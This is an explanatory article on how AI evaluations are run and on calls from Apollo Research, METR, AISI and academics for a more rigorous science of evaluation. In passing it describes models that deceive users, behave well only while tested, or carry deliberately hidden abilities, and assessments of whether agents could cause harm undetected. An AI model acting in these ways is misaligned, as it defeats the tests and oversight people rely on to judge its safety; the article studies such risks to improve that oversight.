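# Calls for a science of AI evaluations, 2023 to 2026

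## What is an AI evaluation, and why did its quality become a public issue?

An AI evaluation, or "eval", is a planned test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, with a stated way of scoring the result. Companies use evaluations to compare models and to decide whether a new one is safe to release. Governments use them to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which test different systems on the same fixed set of tasks. Since 2023, safety researchers, academics, government bodies and some AI companies have argued that evaluations are not rigorous enough for the decisions that depend on them. They often call for a "science of evaluations".

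Part of the difficulty is that no instrument measures mathematical reasoning or skill at hacking directly, as a tape measure does height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such an ability a construct, the social scientists' term for a theoretical quantity that nobody can observe directly. The evaluator sets tasks and infers the ability from the number of successes.

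### From one question to a score

GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, is among the simplest AI evaluations. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently of AI developers, used it to show how many decisions go into a published score.

The evaluator first puts the question into a prompt. Epoch compared four pieces of testing software and found that each used a different prompt format. One ends by asking the model to think step by step, while another asks only for the letter of the right option. The evaluator also sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the defaults ranged from 0 to 1. The evaluator then sends the prompt to the model, often through an outside company that hosts it. Some hosts cut answers off early. With one host, the setting for how hard the model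 should reason never reached the model, and all three levels of effort scored the same.

A grader has to turn the model's text reply into a mark. For GPQA Diamond, a short program usually searches the reply for the chosen letter and checks it against the answer key, so a correct answer in an unexpected layout can score zero. When answers are free text, evaluators often use a second language model as the grader, and the choice of that model can also change the score. Evaluators also need a rule for scoring refusals. The testing firm Vals AI let another model answer the questions that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused, and recorded 93.18% on GPQA Diamond. Counting the refusals as failures made that score fall sharply, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, although the model's knowledge of science was unchanged.

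The last step, averaging, also involves a choice. Suppose a model tries one question four times and gets it right once. The mean across attempts is 0.25. A rule that requires most attempts to be right gives it 0, and "pass@4", which requires only one of the four to be right, gives it 1. Each rule is defensible for some purpose. The mean describes typical performance, and pass@4 describes what a user willing to retry could get. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government bodies, therefore tells evaluators to document the rule they used.

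Test settings affect scores more in some cases than in others. When Epoch AI ran one open model on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain because the test has only 198 questions. The gap was larger in an earlier case. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not tell which ones, because people who publish scores often leave out the prompt and temperature they used.

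### What a test can look for

GPQA Diamond tests capability, meaning what a model is able to do. Propensity tests examine how a model tends to behave, for example whether it deceives a user when that would help it finish a task. Safeguard tests, which include much of what the field calls red-teaming, check whether a model's refusals and filters withstand someone trying to get around them. A single concern can require all three kinds of test. For biological weapons, an evaluator may want to know whether a model could give useful help, whether it would offer that help unprompted, and whether a determined user could extract it.

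A reassuring result in one kind of test can hide a worrying one in another. A model that declines to answer a dangerous question may still be able to answer it. Evaluators measuring capability therefore work on elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance with better prompts, tools, added computation or further training. Evaluators testing safeguards leave the protections on and try to get around them.

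Tests also differ in format. In a multiple-choice test, the model picks from a list. In an agent task, it uses tools to carry out a job over many steps. Software called a scaffold supplies the tools, keeps track of what has happened and allows repeated attempts. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, the agent edits code and the grader runs a suite of software tests on the result. This is closer to real work than answering multiple-choice questions, but the evaluator has more to get wrong. Epoch found that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of trouble with its infrastructure. If an agent can search the web, it may find the answers there.

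### The vocabulary of a good test

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems. A high score is good evidence of skill at such problems, but much weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. For example, a model that behaves well because it detects from a task's wording that it is being tested may behave differently with real users.

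Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result when repeated. If the same model can score 74% on one run and 80% on the next, a three-point gap between two models on a single run is not enough to tell which is better. Even a perfectly reliable test can measure something other than what it was meant to measure.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. When researchers wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, scores dropped significantly, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI judged in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that GPQA had reached that point by May 2026. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues found in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) that nearly half of the 60 benchmarks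 they studied were saturated. They do not always treat saturation as a failure, since saturation of a valid test can mean that models have mastered the task.

It is hard for one test to have every desirable property. Sam Bowman, a specialist in standardized evaluations, said in *Intelligence Testing*, Asterisk's interview with researchers at a large AI laboratory, that he knew of no test that was unsaturated, tracked how useful a model would be in practice, and allowed comparison between laboratories.

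### Why 2023 was the turning point

These problems were not new in 2023, but more began to depend on the results of evaluations. Until then, evaluations of language models had mostly tested for things like bias, truthfulness, toxicity and the recitation of copyrighted text. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test for capabilities that could contribute to harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. These included cyber-offence, manipulation, help with weapons, and a model's ability to copy itself and spread. The group that wrote the paper included academics and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They called these tests dangerous-capability evaluations, and paired them with "alignment evaluations" of whether a model is inclined to use such capabilities harmfully.

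Shevlane and colleagues argued that sufficiently worrying evaluation results should delay a training run or pause one under way, and that developers should release a model gradually, as evidence of its safety builds up. They also proposed, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned (pursues aims its developers did not intend).

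They described three ways evaluations could go wrong. Testers may well miss some of a model's abilities, as happened with GPT-3, which had been in use for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps greatly improved its performance. A model aware of its situation might behave well only while being tested. And people might trust the results too much and release a risky model. Later calls repeatedly raised this last worry, because a clean result shows only that the testers found no danger with the methods they tried.

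Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), effective from 19 September, defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each requiring stricter protections than the last. They were loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that govern work with dangerous pathogens. One trigger for the next level was a 50% overall success rate on a list of tasks testing whether a model could gather resources and keep itself running without human help. Anthropic committed to testing every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that counts better training methods as if they were extra computation. It also committed to pausing training if a model crossed a threshold before the matching protections were ready.

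Anthropic aimed to set its thresholds low enough to leave a sixfold margin in effective compute before the level of real concern. With tests at every fourfold increase, a model that just missed the threshold on one test should cross it on the next, still inside the margin. This works only if the tests detect what the model can do. Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on a model's capabilities, and promised to use close to its best elicitation methods. It also required capability tests to measure what the model could do without its refusals, since a thief who stole the model could easily train those away. A separate round of red-teaming, with the safeguards switched on, would determine whether a model at the next level could be released.

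OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which included a scorecard grading models' risk from low to critical in cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy and the creation of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Models were to take the same tests before and after OpenAI added safeguards, and only those graded medium or below with safeguards in place could be released. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and admitted at the start of the framework that the scientific study of catastrophic AI risk had "fallen far short of where we need to be".

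The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England took place between the two policies. On 2 November 2023, leaders of ten countries and the European Union, meeting with the main AI companies, agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks, both before and after release. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the agreement, says that governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in testing, but it does not require companies to hand over their models. The UK Government still presented the agreement as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) the same day, and the institute's first task was to build an evaluation process in time for the next models.

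By the end of 2023, training schedules, product releases and a new public institute all depended on evaluations. Anthropic had already described how unreliable they were in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), published on 4 October, two weeks after the company's scaling policy took effect. It begins with MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 tasks from mathematics to law. Relabelling the options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could change accuracy by about 5 percentage points. MMLU questions had probably appeared in models' training data, some laboratories used prompting methods known to raise scores, and some questions had wrong answer keys or no answer at all.

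One of Anthropic's examples concerns BBQ, a test of social bias that scores models from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. Some of the company's models scored 0, and staff were pleased until one of the test's designers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether the models were answering the questions at all. They were not, so the score was technically correct but worthless as a measure of bias. Repeating the test would not have exposed this failure of construct validity.

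Anthropic, which had its own interests at stake, complained that HELM, a suite of tests run at Stanford University, gave a misleading impression of Claude because it prompted every model in the same way and ignored the conversational format that Claude had learned in training. On the Stanford side, Mai and Liang (2024) wrote in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that developers often produced their own MMLU scores in inconsistent or problematic ways, and proposed standardized prompts as the remedy. Both complaints seem fair, since uniform prompts make scores comparable, tailored prompts show what a model can do, and a single score cannot fully do both. The two sides agreed that MMLU scores from different laboratories were hard to compare.

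The five-point swing came from a test of general knowledge, so the figure does not apply directly to the tests of dangerous capabilities behind Anthropic's pause rule, but those tests might have the same weakness. For certain risks, the policy allowed a simple multiple-choice test as a first screen, with a more thorough evaluation only for models that scored high on it. A model that lost a few points to formatting could therefore miss the more thorough evaluation. The autonomy tasks are more complex than a multiple-choice test, so there is little reason to expect their results to be steadier. In early 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, still described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

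Public calls for better evaluations came from academic researchers, safety organizations such as Apollo Research, and government institutes and standards bodies, including AISI and NIST. Developers also called for them, with Anthropic among the first.

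## What did AI safety organizations ask for?

Apollo Research, a start-up that tests AI models for signs of deception, made the case for a science of evaluations under that name in January 2024, in *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’*. It first argued that if a test result leads to a decision to block a model's release, the developer may lose a great deal of money and fight the decision in court. Apollo also thought that future laws might tie risk thresholds to particular tests. Results used in these ways would have to withstand lawyers and commercial pressure as well as scientific review, and Apollo judged that current evaluations could not. It cited no lawsuit of this kind over a blocked release, so this part of its case was a forecast.

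Apollo's main evidence was that scores depend heavily on wording. It quoted a 2023 finding by Sclar and colleagues that subtle changes in prompt formatting moved the accuracy of several widely used open models by up to 76 percentage points, about fifteen times the swing Anthropic had reported three months earlier. That figure is a maximum, measured with prompts that first show the model a few worked examples, so it is a poor guide to how much a typical developer's scores vary. Apollo also cited Bsharat and colleagues, who found that offering a model a tip of 300K improved its answers. It concluded that evaluation was still "much more an art than a science".

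Apollo used aviation as its model of how a field develops to the point where it can support regulation. In the first years of the twentieth century, pioneers were trying to get aircraft to fly reliably. Between about 1920 and 1950, governments and industry began to agree on basic standards, through steps such as the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the founding of the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944. After about 1960, regulators backed detailed safety rules with statistical analysis and enforced them. Apollo placed tests of dangerous capabilities at an early stage of this process. Research on fairness and bias had been going on longer, and already had voluntary documentation standards and proposed frameworks for auditing algorithms. A field at the final stage would be "ready for law", meaning that experts agree on the techniques and everyone knows in advance what follows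 from a given result. The comparison is discouraging about timing, since aviation took some fifty years to develop this far.

Apollo listed six questions that a mature field should be able to answer:

1. What precisely does the test measure, and do experts agree that this is a good way to measure it?
2. How much of the range of possible inputs does the test cover? A single prompt with no rewordings covers very little.
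3. Does the result hold under different conditions and in different contexts?
4. How can evaluators make results easier to replicate, so that a rerun gives the same answer?
5. Does the result carry a statistical guarantee, for example that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use?
6. How accurately do results on current systems predict the behaviour of future ones?

The fifth is harder to meet than it may seem. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 independent trials with no failures, and the trials must resemble normal use. Even then, the result would not apply when someone is trying to make the model misbehave.

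Apollo asked the US National Science Foundation, NIST and the AI safety institutes to give grants for research on evaluation methods. It asked the large laboratories to help fund this research too, arguing that they benefit from better methods. It also wanted lawmakers, companies and academics to start meeting early, at least to agree on what the basic terms mean. Apollo was an evaluation start-up and stood to gain from such spending.

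The post called for coordination but offered few procedures. Apollo Research was more concrete in its comments to NIST on the 2023 US executive order on AI, where it described how it had checked its own work. In an experiment on deception, it had given the model a scratchpad to reason in before acting. The staff then worried that the scratchpad might prompt the model to play a deceptive character, so they reran the experiment without it and adjusted their interpretation. Apollo wanted such checks to be routine, along with repeated runs, reworded prompts and outside review. It also argued that red-teamers should be independent of the developer and keep their methods private, because a developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it without removing the danger. It cited the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning, because investigators found that regulators had in effect left significant safety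 checks to the manufacturer.

### When a model fails the test

If a model breaks into a test network once, without help, that shows it can. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or the tester may have used a poor prompt, given it the wrong tools or overlooked a software fault. Anyone who wants to show that a model is safe because it cannot do something has to rule out every other explanation for its failure.

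Apollo illustrated the difficulty with competing scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark that Anthropic had criticized. In December 2023 Google announced that Gemini Ultra had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 using a new prompting method, uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought. But GPT-4 scored higher when both models instead answered each question 32 times and the majority answer was used. Days later Microsoft introduced another prompting method, Medprompt, with which GPT-4 narrowly beat Gemini Ultra's record. The ranking changed without further training of either model. On a general-knowledge test this only affects which company can claim the higher score, but when a tester reports that a model cannot help with a weapon, a new prompting method could soon prove the report wrong.

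One of Apollo's suggestions was that testers report how hard they had looked for a behaviour. They could state how much computation it took to elicit the behaviour for the first time using the best technique known. This would let readers compare models, though it would not account for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

Some readers thought Apollo was setting the wrong standard. They argued that it may be impossible to prove that no prompt or tool could ever make a model do something dangerous, and that a frightening demonstration is enough to make governments act. They also questioned the analogy with flight, because engineers keep an aircraft safe by knowing the conditions it will meet and keeping it within them, and do not have to prove what it could never do. Apollo's side replied that it wanted better demonstrations too, but that people will treat tests that find no danger as good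 news whatever caveats the testers attach, especially when a release depends on the result. That reply seems right for the policies of 2023, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules allowed training or release to go ahead on a negative result. The objection about operating conditions is stronger. Apollo's side granted that aircraft are simpler, but maintained that evaluators should still try to capture most of the variation.

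### How hard should a tester try?

In March 2024 the nonprofit METR, known as ARC Evals until December 2023, released tasks, software and instructions for testing whether a model could do serious harm largely on its own. It labelled the collection version 0.1.

METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) ask testers to first improve the model's training, prompts and tools on a set of practice tasks. Testers then run the model on separate test tasks and read every run that fell short of full marks. What they do next depends on why the model failed. If a bug cut off the instructions, or the model refused on ethical grounds, METR calls the failure "spurious", because a little work would remove it on almost any task. Testers should fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. If the model misunderstood a difficult technical idea, there is no obvious remedy. Testers should try to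 fix such weaknesses on the practice tasks, but count any that remain in the final test as failures. METR treats some cases as tradeoffs. For example, an agent that checks every step may use up its text allowance before it finishes, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes elsewhere. Testers may patch such a failure in the final test, or do their best on the practice tasks and let any remaining failures stand.

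METR counts a refusal as a success because, as in Anthropic's policy, the worry is that someone could steal the model and train the refusals away. The rule gives testers a lot of discretion, so METR wants them to explain every failed run in writing, and an outsider can check the explanations against the record. If exclusions and reruns lower a model's total score, METR regards that as evidence of gaming. METR also asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally a second team then tries to prove them wrong. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method and called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

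METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks for agents. The raw version, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, scored about 5%. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 scored 30% with the same simple scaffold. The score rose to 38% after METR added better tools and prompts, plus a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at every step, but this gain was too small to rule out chance. Two popular open-source scaffolds did worse than METR's simplest one. A tester who skips basic training can therefore miss most of what a model can do, while later refinements seem to matter less. METR was cautious about concluding that later refinements matter less, because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service, had left out several obvious techniques, and expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

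The result bears on another complaint about Apollo's post, that ordinary fine-tuning would remove most of the prompt sensitivity it described. Apollo's response was unsure about this, and noted that some people can access a model only through prompts. Later work suggests that fine-tuning does help, but that lack of access to it is a real obstacle. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter et al. (2025) built models with deliberately hidden abilities and tried to recover them. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a coding task, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can use it. An outside evaluator who can't may wrongly report that a model lacks an ability. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that even fine-tuning could fall short if it relies on human demonstrations and the model does better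 with strategies no human would use.

METR's second proposal was a way to combine many task results into one number. Its example protocol (METR, 2024) sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a skilled person. Level 0 tasks take one to four minutes, level 1 tasks take four to about sixteen, and each further level covers tasks four times as long, up to 256 hours. The tester averages the success rates within each level and adds the averages to get a total, L. The "horizon" in hours is 4^L / 60. A model that scores 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first five levels, and zero on the rest, has an L of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours.

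A model's time horizon can be misleading on its own. In METR's example, a model that fails 30% of tasks lasting several minutes but completes 20% of those lasting weeks gets a time horizon of 2.8 hours, longer than that of a steadier model. METR tells testers to treat such results as a warning that something is wrong with the test.

The protocol also puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer. Suppose a developer's safety argument requires 95% confidence that a model is below some threshold. If the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, the developer must either rerun all the tasks until it no longer does, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold. METR wanted a small team to be able to carry out the whole protocol in about a month for a few million dollars, which limits how much elicitation anyone can demand. If a developer's own team cannot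 get much more out of a model in a month, METR considers that moderately good evidence that nobody else will without a large effort, although the team may still have missed a simple trick.

In July 2025, the British government's institute, AISI, published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which summarizes a checklist that its Science of Evaluations team had introduced over the previous two months. Before an experiment, researchers following it choose a baseline for comparison, decide what kind of analysis they will run and carry out a pilot study. They also guard against leaks of test data and account for differences between the tasks they practise on and those they test on. During the experiment, they look for glaring failures and fix them, check that the model has suitable tools and uses them properly, and try prompting techniques until they run out of promising ones.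 Afterwards, they report what failed as well as what worked, in a common format, so that colleagues do not repeat the work.

AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as multiplying training computation by five to twenty would have. If that figure is right, poor elicitation could use up all of Anthropic's 2023 safety margin, which was sixfold. AISI also matches the effort put into elicitation to the attacker, since a lone amateur and a well-funded group differ in their prompting skill and in the computing power they can afford. Evaluators can then decide how hard to try by asking who might misuse the model, which is easier than meeting a demand for the absolute maximum. AISI still describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and leaves the more intuitive parts of its checklist to evolve with practice.

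AISI's announcement does not mention Apollo, and METR had addressed some of the same topics sixteen months earlier. The influence of METR's work is easier to trace because NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government bodies, refers evaluators of AI agents to METR's example protocol in its July guidance.

### Was the science already there?

Within weeks of Apollo's post, *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), an issue of a newsletter for researchers in the field, supported the post's overall message. But it added comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel", since people had been evaluating AI for decades and measuring minds for even longer.

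John Burden of the University of Cambridge made a fuller version of this argument that July in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024), which distinguishes a system's performance on a test from the capability behind it. For example, a score of 80% on a set of mazes means little unless the reader knows how hard the mazes were. The size of the largest maze a system reliably solves describes the system itself, and should not change if someone adds easier mazes to the test. Burden thought AI researchers had mostly ignored the methods that cognitive scientists use to infer capability from performance. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 125 papers in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* and found that this kind of neglect was general. They identified six schools of evaluation, including safety "evals", that often worked in isolation and used the same words differently. A regulator,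 for instance, may use "capability evaluation" to mean a check on whether a system is safe to deploy, while a business may use it to mean a check on whether the system can do a particular job.

The complaint is partly fair. Apollo credited earlier work on fairness, cited advice on running cognitive tests on language models and urged evaluators to learn from physics, but it barely touched psychometrics, the science of mental measurement. However, Burden also explains that psychometric methods do not transfer easily to AI. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern puzzle, is a good indicator of reasoning ability in people, but in the 1990s programs were beating most people at it without being able to do much else. Many statistical methods in psychology also assume a large population of similar subjects, and there are only a few leading AI models at any time. METR's horizon shows how to combine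 the two traditions. METR grades tasks by difficulty and aims for a score that stays the same when someone adds harder or easier tasks, which is close to what Burden wanted, although METR admits that human working time is a poor measure of difficulty for a machine.

Other readers objected that Apollo had tried to cover too much. One commenter suggested that if "eval" were replaced with "experiment", the post would become a call for a science of every experiment anyone might run on an AI system. A call for a science of capability tests alone, or of tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests, would have been clearer. Apollo admitted that it had struggled with the scope and agreed that the field needed subcategories. It defended the broad title because evaluators need grounds for confidence in any kind of test, and a narrower title would have made readers ask why other tests did not matter.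 Evaluators do need such grounds for every kind of test, but the way to get them differs. Capability testers want to see a model's best performance, while propensity testers often want to see its usual behaviour, and most of Apollo's evidence concerned capability.

### What should follow from a score?

A more basic criticism of safety evaluations in general was that many were not tied to a decision. The critics held that the purpose of a test is to set a point at which people will act. If nobody can say what action a result should trigger, they argued, working that out is often more useful than building the test, and a product release or an alarming incident would probably do more than the test to change minds. They still supported work on evaluations, but wanted simple tests that give the designer little room to influence the result. They also wanted scores that track progress over a wide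 range, because a single pass mark is informative only around the time a model reaches it.

Burden had a similar worry about developers, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 even though its own documentation warned that the model could behave dangerously in some respects. He argued that developers of sufficiently capable systems should have to commit to following an independent evaluation's recommendations, and that only international regulation could make the commitment binding.

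METR partly tied decisions to its scores. Its protocol describes how a developer could set limits on keeping a model's weights, using the model internally, releasing it or training a larger one. The developer would first choose a tolerable probability of catastrophe, then estimate how capable an agent would have to be to cause one, and add a margin for later improvements. But METR would not defend any particular set of limits. It offered only a cautious threshold, saying that a model with a horizon under one hour seemed unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Above that threshold, it often recommended pausing to build better tests. It also warned that a company under pressure could design the new tests to get the answer it wanted.

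METR has since asked for more than tests of finished models. In January 2025 it argued that testing before release was not an adequate framework for managing risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided non-public information, called for regular outside assessment of how developers use AI internally. In July 2026 Apollo called for outside assessments of training runs. By late 2026, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* asked outside assessors to examine a developer's internal incidents, including whether training might be hiding evidence of worse ones. It also asked them to judge whether the developer's AI agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much automation was speeding up the developer's research.

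## What did academic researchers say was missing?

Safety organizations mostly asked how far anyone could trust a model's failure on a test. Many academic researchers thought that evaluators often had not first settled what they were trying to measure. Apollo had put that question first on its list of six but spent most of its post on prompts and elicitation. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), a short workshop paper, is devoted to the problem. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) expands the argument for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. "Academic" is a loose label here, since Hanna Wallach and most of the other contributors work at Microsoft Research.

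### From an idea to a number

Political scientists have long had to measure things like democracy and ideology, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. Wallach and colleagues adapt a four-level measurement scheme that two political scientists, Robert Adcock and David Collier, published in 2001. Their main example is a test of how much text a chatbot produces that demeans social groups.

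The background concept is everything people might mean by demeaning text, about any group at all.

The systematized concept is the explicit definition that evaluators choose from that range. For example, they might define demeaning text as text that dehumanizes or offends women, people over 40 or people with disabilities, or threatens their sense of security or dignity. This definition is still too vague to use for counting, so the evaluators turn to fields such as sociolinguistics for patterns that a reader could point to in the text, like equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The number of times each pattern occurs in a reply is an indicator, and the sum of the indicators is the amount of demeaning text.

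The measurement instrument, which does the counting, could be a team of annotators with written guidelines or a trained classifier, plus a rule for adding up the results. As annotators, sociolinguists may be best at spotting the patterns, and members of the groups know such remarks from experience. Crowdworkers are probably cheapest but may need more training.

The measurements are the numbers evaluators get by applying the instrument to a set of replies, and their meaning depends on where the replies came from. A random sample from ordinary use shows what a typical user is likely to see, while replies to hostile prompts are more useful for building defences. Before a chatbot launches, there is no ordinary use to sample, and prompts from an older chatbot are a poor substitute because what people type depends on the chatbot's previous reply. Evaluators may have to simulate users and check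 that the simulation is realistic.

Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both start from a general definition of a stereotype that does not explain how to recognize one in a sentence, so the crowdworkers they relied on had to use their own ideas. One worker might treat a true generalization about a group as a stereotype while another would not. A score that mixes the two views is hard to interpret, and adding more workers or sentences would not help. A systematized concept would have settled whether true generalizations count before anyone wrote a question.

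Tests of mathematical reasoning have a milder form of the problem. The MATH benchmark was designed to test problem-solving, while FrontierMath was designed around what AI might contribute to mathematical research, so the two scores may not measure the same ability. Tests of whether a model repeats its training data depend on similar choices, which matter in copyright disputes. Evaluators have to decide whether a match of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) is enough or 50 are needed, and whether a translation counts.

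A written definition also lets outsiders debate what a term should mean. Hate speech, for instance, can mean speech that promotes violence or speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing. A policymaker or a member of one of those groups can object to either definition when it is written down, but few of them could work out which one a classifier uses by inspecting it.

Once evaluators have built the instrument, they need evidence that it works, but they have no agreed set of right answers to check it against. Wallach and colleagues recommend seven kinds of check, which can expose faults in the definition as well as in the instrument.

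| Kind of validity | What the evaluator asks | What might turn up in the demeaning-text test |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and the method look reasonable? | A colleague notices that the patterns leave out common slurs |
| Content | Does the definition cover what matters, and does the instrument follow it? | People with disabilities point out that calling them "inspirational" belongs on the list |
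| Convergent | Do the results agree with those of a trusted instrument for the same or a similar concept? | A classifier trained on the same patterns gives very different counts |
| Discriminant | Do the results differ from measurements of other concepts? | The counts are just as high for text that is merely hostile |
| Hypothesis | Do the results confirm what people already know? | Users often complain about demeaning text, but the counts bear no relation to complaints |
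| Predictive | Do the results predict something outside the definition? | The counts do not predict which prompts mentioned the groups |
| Consequential | What happens because of the measurement? | A filter built on the test blocks advice to people writing about their own lives |

In the 2025 paper, Wallach and colleagues also answer objections they had met in conversation. Some colleagues felt that existing tests more or less worked, and they reply that this is no longer good enough now that so many people use the systems. Others already checked their classifiers against labelled data, which Wallach and colleagues consider a very narrow test of validity. They accept the objection that changing the field's habits would take a lot of work, and concede that better measurement does not automatically lead to better policy. Their case rests on worked examples, and they do not show that evaluators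 who follow the scheme get more predictive scores. The stereotyping benchmarks are still fair evidence that leaving out the definition does harm. An overlapping group, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, argue in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* that evaluators should define the context of use and the metric just as explicitly.

### How common is the problem?

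Bean and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, counted how often benchmark designers deal with these matters. They started with 46,114 papers from six major conferences on machine learning and language technology, going back to 2018 for three conferences and 2020 for the rest. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. A small OpenAI model screened out off-topic papers, and 29 expert reviewers went through the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445.

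Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of a contested concept such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare models in 16.0% of the papers, so most gave readers no direct help in judging whether a difference in scores was due to chance. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

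Benchmark developers often chose questions for convenience, and 12.3% of the benchmarks drew only on datasets that were easy to get. Bean and colleagues explain the risk with AIME, a mathematics exam that people take without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

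These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reviewers would probably disagree more about whether a definition is contested than about whether a paper reports a statistical test. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, so the 16% figure does not describe the dangerous-capability tests that developers run before releasing a model.

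Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark designers should define the concept they want to test and separate it from other skills, such as keeping to a strict answer format. They should choose representative questions, be open about the limits of any data they reuse, and prepare for contamination, for example by holding some questions back. They should also use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors that models make, and explain why the test is a valid measure of the concept. The team does not expect every benchmark to meet every item on its checklist, but it wants designers to publish the checklist with a reason for each item they skip.

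GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, is a fairly good benchmark that illustrates this. Its creators realized that arithmetic mistakes could hide sound reasoning, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would prefer the scoring program to do the arithmetic, so that every model gets the same help. They also criticize the creators for not analysing the models' errors.

Comparing benchmarks with one another is a more direct check. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, and scores on these tests should correlate less with scores on tests of something else. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* expresses this with a latent factor model, which treats each score as a combination of an ability that several tests measure and an error specific to that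 test.

Agreement between benchmarks is weak evidence that they measure what their designers claim, unless the scores also predict something other than results on similar tests. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in a paper also titled *Position*, using an imagined benchmark called IntelliBench. Its designers say it measures general intelligence because models that score well on similar benchmarks also score well on this one. If the older benchmarks never measured intelligence, that agreement counts against the claim. All of the benchmarks might instead reflect how much computation went into training each model.

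### What cognitive science has to offer

Prediction is also central to Burden's case for learning from the study of human and animal minds. People evaluate a system to find out how well it will do on new tasks, and an average score predicts this poorly.

HELM, the Stanford test suite that Anthropic had criticized, uses only English film reviews to test whether a model can tell favourable writing from unfavourable. Burden imagines a program that has no grasp of tone but could score quite well by identifying the film, looking up its average rating online and answering "positive" if the rating is high. HELM's designers had partly guarded against such shortcuts by adding reviews with small edits that reverse the verdict. Burden praises this and considers HELM one of the better large benchmarks.

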